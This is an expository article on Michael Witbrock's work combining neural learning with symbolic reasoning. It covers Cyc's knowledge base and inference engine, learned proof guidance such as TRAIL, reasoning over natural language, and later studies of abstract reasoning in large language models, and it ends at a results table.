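# Michael Witbrock on combining neural learning and structured reasoning in general AI

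## Witbrock's work at Cyc and IBM

Michael Witbrock is a New Zealand computer scientist who works on machine reasoning and leads the Strong AI Lab at the University of Auckland. He holds that general AI, with the full range of human thinking ability, will come from combining learned skills with reusable knowledge, step-by-step reasoning and reliable causal inference. According to HRNZ's speaker biography, *Michael Witbrock*, he earned his doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University with a dissertation on machine learning for speaker modelling. One of his early papers, listed in Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Michael Witbrock*, implemented back-propagation, the standard way of training a neural network, on a parallel computer called GF11. In 2001 he joined Cycorp, the company in Austin, Texas, behind a long-running project to express common sense as logic. He became its vice president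 for research, later managed a group at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center, and then moved to Auckland.

His speech work used neural networks, while his Cycorp work belongs to the tradition of symbolic AI. A neural network learns from examples. To tell voices apart, it adjusts its internal numbers during training, without anyone writing rules for how voices differ. It handles messy input well, but it needs many examples, and its numbers are hard for a person to interpret. Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements and uses rules to draw conclusions from them. It can reach a conclusion that nobody entered and show every step, but somebody has to supply the statements.

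### How Cyc works

Doug Lenat left a Stanford professorship to start the Cyc project in late 1984. He wanted Cyc to contain the knowledge that people never bother to state. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader already knows them, so Lenat's team typed them in. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006), which Witbrock co-wrote, justifies the effort on the grounds that programs with only specialist knowledge break when a problem falls slightly outside their specialty, and that a broad base of background knowledge would support tasks no one had foreseen.

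Cyc has a knowledge base (the store of facts and rules), an inference engine that derives new statements from stored ones, and a language component that translates between English and Cyc's formal language, CycL. Witbrock (2009), in lecture slides for a doctoral course, used the sentence "All dogs have ears" to teach CycL. Without the prefixes that mark Cyc's terms, it reads:

```
(implies
  (isa ?DOG Dog)
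  (anatomicalBodyParts ?DOG Ear))
```

The question mark makes `?DOG` a variable, so the rule applies to anything substituted for it. The word `isa` expresses membership in a collection, so the rule means that every dog has ears. Another basic word, `genls`, makes one collection a subset of another, as in `(genls Dog Mammal)`.

Suppose now that someone has entered two facts, that Rover is a beagle and that beagles are a kind of dog, and a user asks which body parts Rover has:

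```
(anatomicalBodyParts Rover ?PART)
```

1. The engine finds no stored fact about Rover's body parts. It does find a rule whose conclusion has the right shape. Putting Rover in place of `?DOG` turns the question into a smaller one: is Rover a dog?
2. Nobody entered that either. But Rover is a beagle, beagles fall under dogs, and a general axiom makes any member of a collection a member of every larger collection around it.
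3. Rover is therefore a dog, the rule applies, and the engine returns `Ear` along with the steps that led there.

Cyc also holds knowledge about which sentences make sense. The relation `biologicalMother` accepts only an animal as its first argument and a female animal as its second. One such constraint replaces a great many separate rules. Matuszek and her co-authors give "Julia gave birth to a prime number" as an example of the kind of nonsense these constraints exclude.

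The same paper shows how much labour this takes. Recording that Martin Luther burned a papal document in 1520 required separating the burned copy from the text as a work, since otherwise the engine could conclude that the work no longer existed. By 2006 the project had taken about 900 person-years. Cycorp's papers of the time put the result at between two million and a little over three million facts and rules.

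### Getting knowledge in

Witbrock's job was to speed this up. In *Searching for Common Sense* (2005), Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues tried to make Cyc fill gaps in its knowledge from the web. Their program picked a question that the knowledge base could express but might not be able to answer, such as who founded a given organisation. It turned the question into fragments of English ("founded by", "founder"), sent them to Google, and searched the results for a phrase that could name a founder. It then turned each match into a candidate fact in CycL.

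The inference engine then tried to prove each candidate true or false from the knowledge already in Cyc. In the paper's example, the engine can refute a candidate naming the sculptor Auguste Rodin as a founder of Palestine Islamic Jihad, because Rodin died 72 years before the group began. Next, the program translated each surviving candidate back into English and searched Google a second time, discarding any that returned no page. A person reviewed the remaining candidates.

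The authors ran this on 134 relations, with 348 questions and some 4,300 searches:

| Outcome for the 1,016 candidate facts | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Contradicted by the knowledge base | 4 |
| Already in the knowledge base | 384 |
| Rejected by the second Google search | 566 |
| New and verified | 61 |

Of the 61, the reviewer found 32 true and 29 false, so a "verified" fact was right only about half the time and still needed human review. The reviewer also checked 53 of the rejected candidates and found 8 true, which brought the true new facts among those reviewed to 40. Matuszek and colleagues report 77 "novel, correct facts", but that figure combines the 32 true facts the filter accepted with 45 false candidates it correctly rejected. They also say that the filter recognised 80 percent of the true facts, which holds only within the reviewed sample. If the 53 were typical of all 566 rejections,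 the filter discarded roughly 85 true facts while keeping 32.

The small number in the first row matters more for Witbrock's later argument. Cyc could detect logical contradictions, which a search engine could not, but this removed four candidates out of a thousand, including the claims that Iran lies north of Iran and that Iraq is a subdivision of Iran. That count somewhat understates Cyc's contribution, because its knowledge had already shaped the questions and limited which phrases could count as answers. Cyc also identified the 384 duplicates. Still, most of the checking relied on the web. When choosing what to ask about, the program favoured entities with many stored facts, and the best-described people in the knowledge base tended to be Cycorp's own staff.

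General rules proved harder to acquire than single facts. In the 2009 slides, Witbrock describes a program that looked for patterns among Cyc's facts and proposed about 150 rules to explain them. Two reviewers judged 7.5 percent of the rules, or around eleven, good enough to add unchanged, and another 35 percent usable after a quick edit by an expert. One good rule was that people take part in the projects they manage. One bad rule was that if Annie is married and not a programmer, and her friend Dave is a plumber, then Annie must be a plumber. Nothing in the data contradicted this, but a person can see at once that it is silly by using the common sense that the project was trying to capture.

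### Searching it fast enough

Adding knowledge makes the second difficulty worse. At each point in a derivation, many steps are logically valid but few lead to the answer, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of rules and facts. One of Witbrock's slides compares the four million axioms in Cyc with the fewer than one hundred relevant to a particular proof, with the label "1000x speedup".

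Cyc's engineers had dealt with this by hand. The engine contained about a thousand specialised reasoning modules, and a component called the Tactician chose the next step using rules of thumb that programmers had tuned for years. *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues, 2007), which Witbrock co-authored, replaced those rules with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a score, and keeps what scores well.

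Each candidate controller consisted of five very small networks, one for each type of step. A network took in a few features of a possible step, such as how many answers it would probably generate, and put out a single number; the engine then tried the steps in order of that number. The authors started with 100 controllers with random settings, scored each on a set of queries, and bred new ones from the best. The score was

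fitness = − (steps used) − 10,000 × (queries missed)

where a missed query is one that the hand-tuned Tactician could answer and the learned one could not. Without the penalty, the best strategy would have been to give up quickly on everything.

Training used 382 queries and testing used 381 others. After fourteen rounds of breeding, the best controller in each of three separate runs had a better score on the test queries than the hand-tuned one. Once the authors built the learned controller into Cyc itself, it reached a first answer about twice as fast as the old one in the median case, but its mean was about 30 percent slower because it did badly on a few very long queries. The two controllers answered nearly the same queries. Out of 1,648, the learned controller missed 13 that the old one answered, and the old one missed 9 that the learned one answered.

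This result is real but narrow. Most of the gain came from one change, choosing a method that delivers its first results early over one that finishes the whole job slightly sooner. Taylor and colleagues also switched off the steps in which the engine applies a general rule to turn one question into another, as in the first step of the Rover example, because such proofs are much harder. They expected learning to help there too but left it for later. In his slides, Witbrock reports an average improvement of about 30 percent, from 2,013 seconds for the controller's first generation to 1,356 for the trained one. The hand-tuned Tactician took 1,271 seconds in the same test, but it had the advantage of running inside the engine, while the learned controller ran outside it.

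By 2009 Witbrock's slides described a broader platform, in which a supervising program receives a query and passes it to whichever reasoner suits it, such as a theorem prover, the mathematics package Mathematica, a neural network or a paid human worker. In one example, a plug-in fetches a neural network's weights from a knowledge base and passes them to another plug-in, which runs the network on the query. Another slide applies the idea to pictures. A vision program proposes labels for each region of an image, and stored knowledge about houses (windows are usually glass, walls are rectangular) narrows the options. These were designs, and the slides give no accuracy figures. They show that he wanted to combine learned and symbolic parts in one system about a decade before large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, became the centre of the field.

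### The verdict on Cyc

Cycorp presents the project as a success. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), it argues that machine learning finds correlation and not causation, needs large amounts of data and cannot explain its results, and that Cyc's tens of millions of rules avoid all of these faults. It sells the system for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. The most concrete cases come from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). The Cleveland Clinic worked with Lucid, a company set up to commercialise Cyc, on finding patients for clinical studies and giving reasons for each selection. In finance, the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, from which it inferred that they knew each other. This is a good example of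 useful common-sense reasoning, but the account came from Lucid's chief executive and included no error rate or comparison with an ordinary database query.

Yuxi Liu wrote a long history of Cyc from archival material, published in *Yuxi on the Wired*, and calls it an obituary. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence after 40 years, 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, and says Cycorp's secrecy made the situation worse. This judgement on the original goal is hard to dispute. Witbrock, Lenat and their co-authors said something close to it in 2005, when they wrote that Cyc's promise of enough knowledge to learn from language as people do "has not yet been fulfilled".

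That judgement is too harsh if applied to everything Cyc produced. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, calls the free portion of Cyc's concepts very useful, and his group at Northwestern University built it into systems for understanding sketches and drawing analogies. Stephen Wolfram, who knew Lenat, agreed "wholeheartedly" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, and then asked how to encode it. Lenat himself had not expected logic to do everything. In a 1995 passage reprinted in *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, he guessed that most applications would draw on several sources, "one of which will be Cyc", with neural nets among the others.

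Witbrock's conclusions from these years were more modest than either verdict. In another set of slides, Witbrock (2010) wrote that Cyc's content was large but that a system meant to support everyone all the time needs "very broad coverage and high accuracy". In the joint papers, he and his colleagues concluded that existing knowledge helps a program learn more and that learning can guide inference. He does not call writing rules by hand a mistake anywhere in this work. The experiments suggest that hand-entered logic could not grow fast enough to support general AI, but that is an interpretation of the results, and he does not state it in these sources.

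### IBM

According to the HRNZ biography, Witbrock led work at IBM "at the intersection of learning and reasoning". Two systems he co-authored addressed the two difficulties he had met at Cycorp. One, from 2019, answered science-exam questions by rewriting each question as search queries, much as the 2005 program had turned CycL into phrases for Google. The other, TRAIL, by Maxwell Crouse and colleagues, addressed the same problem as the Tactician, using reinforcement learning to guide a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs in formal logic.

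At Cycorp, English had to be translated into CycL before any reasoning could start. The University of Auckland's *Professor Michael Witbrock* lists his later research interests, which include teaching deep learning systems to reason and "Natural Language as a knowledge representation".

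## His argument for joining learned skills to explicit knowledge

Witbrock returned to New Zealand in 2019 to start the Broad AI Lab at Auckland, and the government put about $4 million into the research, according to Scoop's *AI for good* (2019). The term "broad AI" came from Bowen Zhou, a former IBM colleague, and Witbrock used it loosely. In the University of Auckland's *AI for everyone and the end of work as we know it*, he describes broad AI as able to do all the thinking that humans do, which makes it the same as general AI. In an August 2019 opinion piece, *Why it's ideal to delegate complex tasks to AI*, he expects "broad, and then general, AI", which makes it a step towards general AI. The lab's projects fit this weaker sense, since they aimed at systems that could carry knowledge and skills from one kind of problem to another.

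Witbrock makes his case most fully in *Learning to Reason* (2019), the slides of a talk he gave remotely that November to a Hong Kong workshop on common-sense inference.

### Skills and knowledge

The talk begins with psychology, in which Witbrock has an honours degree. System 1 is fast, automatic and unconscious, and responds in much the same way every time. System 2 is slow, deliberate and conscious, and can put familiar pieces together in new ways. Witbrock attributes System 1 to mammals, birds, fish, insects and reptiles, and System 2 mostly to humans, along with apes, cetaceans, octopuses and parrots.

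He also distinguishes two kinds of learning. People and machines acquire a skill through training, which takes many examples, and the skill transfers poorly to other tasks. Knowledge comes through instruction, and someone can pick it up by reading, listening or watching and then use it widely. For instance, learning to ride a bicycle takes many attempts and doesn't help with swimming, but someone who reads once that a bridge has closed can change every route that crosses it.

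By 2019 machine learning had done very well at skills such as speech recognition, translation and playing games. The Big Q's introduction to a lecture Witbrock gave the next year describes chess and Go as "difficult but uncomplicated", unlike the complex tasks for which people need knowledge and reasoning. On the workshop slides, he asks what had happened to knowledge and reasoning, and how to combine them with skills and learning.

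In the lab's notice to prospective research students, the University of Auckland describes System 1 as largely non-symbolic and System 2 as largely symbolic. This is a step from psychology to engineering, and it does not follow from the psychology. A human brain uses neurons for both quick skill and slow reasoning, so the difference between them does not imply that a machine needs two kinds of machinery. Handling symbols could itself be a learned skill, and both the word "largely" and several of Witbrock's proposals allow for that.

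### Knowledge as stored inductive bias

Witbrock defines symbolic AI as applying knowledge "stored in a use-agnostic form" to new problems. Cyc's rule that dogs have ears is use-agnostic because whoever entered it did not need to know which question it would help answer. He then restates the idea for machine-learning researchers, describing knowledge as "stored inductive bias", which reduces the amount of new data a learner needs.

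Inductive bias is whatever a learner brings to a task that narrows the possibilities before it sees any examples. Suppose a learner must find the one correct rule among about a million candidates, and each well-chosen example eliminates half of those left. It needs 20 examples, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If prior knowledge reduces the candidates to about a thousand, it needs 10. Reuse matters so much to Witbrock because a fact that reduces the candidates for many tasks saves examples on all of them.

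This explains well why a learner should not start from nothing, but it is a weaker argument for explicit statements because the definition does not require any particular format. A sentence in a knowledge base qualifies, and so do a network's weights if earlier training lets the network learn a new task from fewer examples.

Witbrock's work at IBM gave mixed evidence on how much explicit knowledge helped. In *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Reformulation with Background Knowledge*, Musa, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to choose the important words in a question, then used those words to search a collection of science text. Some versions also received information from ConceptNet, a public network of common-sense relations. One question asked how heat from a cup of tea had reached the spoon. The version without ConceptNet chose "tea heat tea transferred", leaving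 out "spoon", while one of the versions with ConceptNet chose "heat tea transferred spoon". ConceptNet made no real difference to how well the network picked words that people had marked as important, but the researchers report that it improved the passages the search returned.

Witbrock's remaining premise, stated in the lab's notice, is that natural language is the main store of existing knowledge. His favourite example was molecular biology, where a new paper appears every few seconds and researchers cannot keep up with the literature. The University of Auckland article calls this reliance on natural language a significant barrier, since the programs of the time could not reason reliably over ordinary text. Text therefore held far more knowledge than Cyc's staff could ever type in, but in a form that a logic engine could not use.

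### From logic to poetry

Witbrock places written knowledge on a scale that runs from mathematical logic through computer programs, careful legal language, scientific writing, formal narrative, informal narrative and fiction to poetry and song. Statements at the logic end are precise and programs can reuse them reliably, but they express little. Expressiveness rises and precision falls towards the poetry end. He draws similar scales for pictures, from relational graphs and circuit diagrams to abstract art, and for data, from serialised data structures to raw observations. He counts all of this, including photographs and songs, as symbolic knowledge, a much wider meaning than the term had at Cycorp.

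"Low expressiveness" is misleading if taken literally, because formal logic can express nearly all of mathematics. The practical limit is how much a person can state with reasonable effort. To record Luther's burning of a papal document, Cyc's staff had to distinguish the physical copy from the work itself, a distinction that readers of an English sentence make for themselves. Witbrock gives no measurements for the scale, so it is best read as a rough ordering.

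He wanted reasoning at several points on this spectrum because each end has strengths the other lacks. Exact representations are efficient and accurate where they exist, and he wanted computers to build more of them from text with little human help. For everything else, he proposed that a system should learn to draw inferences in language as reliably as it can, estimate how unreliable they are where possible, and report that estimate with an explanation.

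### Is Honolulu a city?

In these slides, reasoning is one operation that a system repeats. The system interprets a problem, uses knowledge to turn it into simpler problems, solves those, and combines their solutions into an answer. It can solve a simpler problem by using an answer it already knows, applying a skill, or breaking the problem down again. Learned skills therefore fit naturally into reasoning. If one of the simpler problems is whether a photograph shows a dog, an image classifier can answer that.

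Witbrock's example is the question "Is Honolulu a city?" The system has two alternative rules. A place is a city if it is the capital of a country or if it has more than 70,000 inhabitants.

```
Is Honolulu a city?
   EITHER  Is Honolulu the capital of a country?    No
   OR      How many people live in Honolulu?        351,800 (2016)
           Is 351,800 more than 70,000?             Yes
Answer: yes, because it has more than 70,000 inhabitants
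```

The capital rule turns the question into one about capitals, and the answer is no. The system can still try the population rule, which produces two linked sub-questions, finding a number X and then checking that X is greater than 70,000. The system looks up 351,800, compares it with 70,000, and passes the result back up with the reason.

Witbrock notes on the slide that the answer to the capital question would have been yes between 1845 and 1893, when Honolulu was the capital of the Hawaiian Kingdom, so a careful system must keep track of dates. The population rule is too broad. The state of Hawaii and New Zealand each have more than 70,000 inhabitants, but neither is a city. A human reader assumes that the rule is about towns, but someone would have to state that restriction for a logic engine, as in Cyc's constraints on relations. A small town that meets neither rule's condition might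 still be a city, because each condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In the abstract for his University of Otago talk *Learning to Reason*, Witbrock says that most question-answering systems in 2019 picked out a span of text as the answer, while newer ones formed a short chain from question to answer. Neither kind repeatedly broke problems down, built an answer back up from the parts, or stored background knowledge to help with those steps.

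One system he describes on the slides closely matches DecompRC, which Min, Zhong and colleagues presented in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019). DecompRC splits a question such as "Which team does the tournament's most valuable player play for?" into "Which player?" and "Which team does that player play for?" It tries several fixed patterns for splitting the question, answers the parts with an existing reading model, and picks the most promising result. Witbrock objected to the fixed patterns and the limit of two sub-questions. But Min and colleagues found that three patterns covered 92 percent of the multi-step questions they sampled from the benchmark. The tests of the time hardly required deeper reasoning, so researchers had little reason to build systems capable of it.

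### Why pure logic does not scale

Witbrock calls the Honolulu example "kind of trivial" when written in a logic-like notation, but he gives two reasons, both familiar from Cyc, why the method breaks down on larger problems. First, an enormous number of facts or methods might apply at each step, which he calls "intractable". Second, people have never converted most of what they know into logic or computer programs, which he calls "impractical".

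A small calculation, which is not Witbrock's, shows how bad the search problem is. Suppose 1,000 options are available at each step and the answer takes four steps:

- Without a guide, there are 1,000⁴ sequences to try, or a trillion. At a million a second, that takes more than eleven days.
- If a learned guide picks the ten best options each time, there are 10⁴ sequences, or 10,000. At the same speed, that takes a hundredth of a second.

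This comparison doesn't include the guide's own computation. To pick ten options, the guide has to score all 1,000, and it does so at 1,111 points in the search (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000). That makes about 1.1 million scorings, which is still a tiny fraction of a trillion. The larger risk is that the guide leaves the right option out of its ten, in which case the search fails.

### Reasoning as a game

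Witbrock listed five things to try: treat reasoning as a game and apply reinforcement learning; treat logic as another natural language and translate into it; learn to reason directly with text; learn to rewrite text to be more like logic; and work on problems already in logic, such as formal mathematics. Only the game proposal deals with the size of the search. Translation, text reasoning and rewriting address the shortage of knowledge expressed in logic, and working on formal mathematics avoids it.

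Theorem proving can naturally be treated as a game in which the position is everything the prover has derived so far, a move applies an inference rule to a statement, and finding a proof wins. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to First-Order Logic Theorem Proving* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2019), which Witbrock co-authored, presents TRAIL, an IBM system built on this idea. A neural network takes the position as input and gives each available move a probability. An existing prover called Beagle carries out the chosen move and returns the new position.

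TRAIL starts with random play. A failed attempt earns nothing. After a successful one, each move that the finished proof used earns a reward, which is larger the faster the attempt was, and the wasted moves earn nothing. Training then lowers this quantity:

loss = − E[ r × log P(move | position) ] − λ × entropy

Here E is an average over the moves played, r is the reward, and P is the probability the network gave to the move. Lowering the loss makes rewarded moves more likely. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability across moves, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term, which keeps the network from settling too early on one way of playing.

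Crouse and colleagues tested it on two sets of problems from Mizar, a library of formal mathematics, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem:

| Problems solved | M2k (2,003 problems) | MPTP2078 (2,078 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E, hand-tuned for over two decades | 1,922 | 998 |
| TRAIL | 1,561 | 910 |
| Beagle alone | 1,543 | 742 |
| plCop, the best earlier system of this kind | 1,359 | 782 |

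TRAIL's figures come from the best of ten rounds on the same problems it was practising on. When trained on one set and tested on the other, it solved 1,510 problems in the easier set, where it fell slightly behind Beagle, and 812 in the harder one, where its lead over Beagle shrank from 168 problems to 70. E remained ahead throughout. *Learning to Guide a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (2021) reports that a later version of TRAIL, after learning from scratch, beat a leading traditional prover on a standard benchmark.

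This is good support for using learning to guide logic. The combination is also unusually safe because the prover applies only valid rules, so bad guidance wastes time but cannot make a false proof pass. However, the method needs problems that are already in logic, so it does not address Witbrock's other difficulty.

### Reasoning directly over text

Three months after the Hong Kong talk, an outside group published a test of the idea that a network could reason over English. For *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) wrote a program that generated small sets of facts and rules in logic, worked out what followed, and turned everything into simple English. One set includes the facts that Bob is big and round, and the rules that big people are rough and that rough people are green. They trained RoBERTa, a network that had already learned from a large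 amount of text, to judge whether statements such as "Bob is green" were true.

The network scored about 99 percent. After training on problems of up to three steps, it scored 97.6 percent on problems that needed five. After training on problems of up to two steps, it scored only 37 percent on the five-step problems, so its ability to generalise depended heavily on its training. Clark and colleagues leave open whether the network was really reasoning.

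The result is good evidence that a program can skip the translation into logic. They note that few systems could reliably translate even several sentences of text into a formal theory, which made this route more attractive than Witbrock's translation proposal. But each problem had at most 16 facts and nine rules, all given to the network, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding the right fact among millions. The finished system worked without a logic engine, but its training depended on a logic program that supplied every correct answer.

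Witbrock's lab took up the same task in *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language* (Bao, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which compared RoBERTa with a much smaller network built to reason by going over the rules several times. On each pass, the small network selects the relevant rules and updates its working state. After training on examples with the rules in a regular order, both networks scored over 99 percent on similar examples. On a test with shuffled rules, the small network scored 74.7 percent and RoBERTa scored 50.3 percent.

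Bao and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa had relied on the order of the rules. That is plausible, but the shuffled test also had about ten times as many entities and more than three times as many types of relation, so order may not explain the whole drop. Training on shuffled examples raised RoBERTa's score on the same test to 99.5 percent, without any change to the network's design.

RoBERTa also did better than the small network when the language became more natural. On problems of up to five steps, it scored 96.7 percent against the small network's 87.9. When the test included sentences that people had reworded, such as "Harry seems to be round", RoBERTa's score fell to 94.9 percent and the small network's to 74.1. This was a short move along Witbrock's scale from logic towards ordinary speech, and it lowered the score of the network with built-in reasoning far more than that of the one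 with broad experience of text.

Reasoning in text also lacks the safety that TRAIL had, because a wrong step can produce a wrong answer. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, a ten-step argument is entirely right only about 60 percent of the time. Witbrock sensibly asked that systems estimate and report their unreliability, but he did not say how they could do this.

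### Helpful or necessary?

The premises make a good case that combining learning with explicit knowledge helps. Fokoue (2019) explains the practical argument well in *Unifying Learning and Reasoning*, a set of slides from IBM, where he worked with Witbrock. He asks whether a crocodile can run a steeplechase. A search engine needs a page that contains the answer, and a logic engine needs complete and correct facts about crocodiles and jumping. A neural network needs a great deal of training data, and its results are hard to interpret. Learning can make up for the effort of search and of building knowledge bases, while reasoning can make up for the need for data and the lack of explanations.

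Combining learned skills with explicit knowledge is necessary only if a network cannot absorb knowledge from text in a form it can reuse widely, or cannot learn to reason over many steps without an outside reasoner. Witbrock correctly observed that the systems of 2019 did neither well. He gave no argument that further training could not fix this, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train large language models to reason. His premise that skills transfer poorly was about the networks of that time and might not hold for later ones.

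He does not seem to have intended the stronger claim. The lab's notice says only that skill learning and reasoning "might be unified", and Witbrock wrote in August 2019 that nobody knew how difficult broad reasoning was, since humans were the only example. His plan for question answering was to learn how to break problems down and how to assemble the answers. He proposed using networks such as GPT-2, an early large language model, to find common representations for logic, language and programs. In the Otago abstract he called the goal "learning-based, quasi-symbolic AI". In this approach, much of the combining could happen inside a learned system that works with explicit statements, without a separate logic engine.

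The IBM slides also describe a system the group built to judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether two farmers using horses for farm work are ploughing the fields. It took the links between horses, farms and ploughing from ConceptNet, a hand-built graph, and it had the best results on the SciTail benchmark when the paper came out. By the time Fokoue gave the talk, models based on BERT, a network trained in advance on large amounts of text, had overtaken it. Explicit knowledge might have improved the BERT models too, but general training on text had already raised scores more than ConceptNet had.

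## What large language models changed in his view, and what they did not

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could answer questions using what it had learned from ordinary text, without anyone first translating that text into logic. Over the next two years, Witbrock came to expect general AI much sooner than he had before. His research group kept working on how to make learned systems reason reliably.

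### Shorter forecasts

In 2019 Witbrock thought general AI was all but certain within 156 years and would probably come much sooner. In 2020 he expected it well before 2100. In February 2023, on RNZ's *AI gathers pace*, he warned of AI like "google on steroids" and of more disruption than social media had caused in its early years. By June 2024 he believed that AI systems with intelligence comparable to a human's could appear within five to ten years (between 2029 and 2034), according to Watson (2024) in *AI expert says human displacement likely in 10 years*.

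These forecasts are not directly comparable. In 2019 he gave an outer limit that he was nearly sure of, and in 2024 he gave a date by which something could happen, so he could hold both views without contradiction. But in 2019 he had also written that nobody knew how difficult broad reasoning was, and five years later he suggested that it might take less than a decade. Progress in language models is the obvious explanation, though he did not give Watson a technical reason.

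His last known statement on the subject appeared in the University of Auckland's *The architects of AI* in December 2024. He again gave a timeframe of five to ten years, this time for the change that society should prepare for. His rough bet was that AI systems would keep improving until they were generally more capable than humans at many tasks.

### The same aims under a new name

Witbrock's Broad AI Lab became the Strong AI Lab, but its statement of aims stayed almost word for word the same. The Strong AI Lab's *Reasoning with natural language* still proposes combining deep learning with symbolic AI's knowledge representation, knowledge capture and automated reasoning. It still lists game playing, translation and simple question answering as the surprising recent advances, and describes them as "particular skills, not broad competences". That description was fair in 2019 but not after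 ChatGPT, so the wording may be unchanged only because nobody revised the page.

The December 2024 interview is better evidence. Witbrock was most excited about "more reliable kinds of thinking", and his example was "embedding reliable causal inference". Causal inference means working out what an action would change, not just noticing that two things tend to occur together. "Embedding" suggests that he wanted this ability inside the learning system, but one word is weak evidence for that.

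In the same article, the University says he wanted AI to learn from data "without preconceptions". Taken literally, this contradicts his 2019 argument for knowledge as stored inductive bias, since inductive bias is a kind of preconception. But the phrase is the University's paraphrase, and he more likely meant that a system should not adopt people's false assumptions.

He also said that confabulation, his preferred word for AI "hallucination", is "something humans do all the time". This is a good argument that confabulation doesn't rule out general intelligence, since humans have general intelligence. Confabulation can still do harm, and according to the article, one of his aims is to reduce it.

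His group's papers show in more detail where he thought structure was still needed, but only indirectly, because he was one of several authors and usually not the first. The *Our Team* page of the NAOInstitute, which he co-directs in Auckland with Gillian Dobbie, lists two of the lead authors, Gaël Gendron and Qiming Bao, as doctoral candidates. Gendron worked on causal graphs for deep learning, and Bao on logical reasoning over natural language.

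### Finding a pattern from a few examples

In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could find a general rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. One of the easier tasks gave the model several lists of numbers before and after a hidden rule was applied, such as swapping the first two items with the next two.

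The hardest set was ARC, François Chollet's collection of coloured-grid puzzles (not the AI2 science questions with the same abbreviation). Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. Gendron's team gave the grids to the models as arrays of numbers. GPT-4 solved 11.9 percent of the puzzles, and GPT-3.5 solved 3.3 percent. On the list functions, GPT-4 solved 51.4 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help overall, and asking them to write a program for the rule usually made the results worse.

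The researchers then trained a small open model, LLaMA2, on another set of pattern puzzles called RAVEN, where the solver picks the next picture from eight options. Its score on new puzzles of the same kind rose from 13.5 percent to 97.7. The training puzzles had one shape in each picture, and on puzzles with four it scored 55.7 percent. Gendron and his co-authors count this as a failure to generalise, but guessing would give 12.5 percent and the model scored 7.3 before this training, so it had learned a good deal that carried over.

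They suggested that models trained only to predict text lack something fundamental for abstract reasoning, and that causal methods or program-writing might supply it. Yun (2025) repeated the earlier tests in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* and also found poor results, but argued from further experiments that those results did not justify such a strong conclusion.

The 2023 scores are out of date. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent of a hidden set of ARC puzzles, and 87.5 percent with far more computation. The comparison with 2023 is not exact, because the puzzles were different and OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public ones. But o3 is still a language model, further trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The suggestion might hold for models trained only to predict text, but it was a poor guide to what further training could do.

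### Logic in the training data

*Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning* (Bao, Peng and colleagues, 2023) addresses the shortage of clear examples of logical reasoning on the web. The method uses logic to produce new examples for a learned model by rewriting sentences in ways that keep or change their logical meaning.

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a way of writing a sentence's meaning as a graph of concepts and their relations. For example, the sentence "If Alan is kind, then Bob is clever" can be written as such a graph.

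1. A learned model converts the sentence into a graph. In simplified form, the graph says that Bob is clever on the condition that Alan is kind.
2. The program applies a law of logic. The law of contraposition allows it to swap the two halves and negate both, since "if A then B" means the same as "if not B then not A".
3. A second learned model converts the new graph back into English: "Alan isn't kind if Bob isn't clever."
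4. The program also makes a sentence with a different meaning by adding or removing a negation at random, such as "Alan isn't kind if Bob is clever."

```
Before:  clever (Bob)       condition: kind (Alan)
After:   NOT kind (Alan)    condition: NOT clever (Bob)
```

The program uses three other laws, for double negation, changing the order of "and" statements, and turning "if" statements into "or" statements. The double-negation law shows how hard it is to apply exact logic to ordinary words. To avoid clumsy sentences with two negatives, the program turns "The bald eagle is strong" into "The bald eagle is not weak" and treats them as equivalent, even though an eagle of average strength is neither strong nor weak.

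Bao and colleagues used almost 15,000 pairs of sentences to train two smaller models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. For each original sentence, training lowers this quantity:

loss = − log [ exp(h₊) / (exp(h₊) + exp(h₋)) ]

Here h₊ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the original sentence and the equivalent one, and h₋ is the similarity between those of the original and the non-equivalent one. If h₊ is 2 and h₋ is 0, the loss is about 0.13; if the values are swapped, it is about 2.13. The model therefore learns to represent logically equivalent sentences as similar, even when a non-equivalent sentence shares more words with the original.

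The researchers added the rewritten sentences to the question rather than retraining GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. One exam passage, for instance, supports the conclusion that people without keyboarding skills cannot write essays on a word processor. The correct option states this the other way round, that people who can write essays on a word processor have keyboarding skills. When the question includes both versions, the model does not have to convert one into the other itself.

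They tested the models on ReClor, which uses questions from American business and law school admission tests, and LogiQA, which uses civil service exam questions:

| Percent correct | ReClor, before | ReClor, after | LogiQA, before | LogiQA, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 53.2 | 56.9 | 34.5 | 38.1 |
| DeBERTa | 70.5 | 77.6 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 37.3 | 39.5 |
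| GPT-4 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 53.9 | 58.1 |

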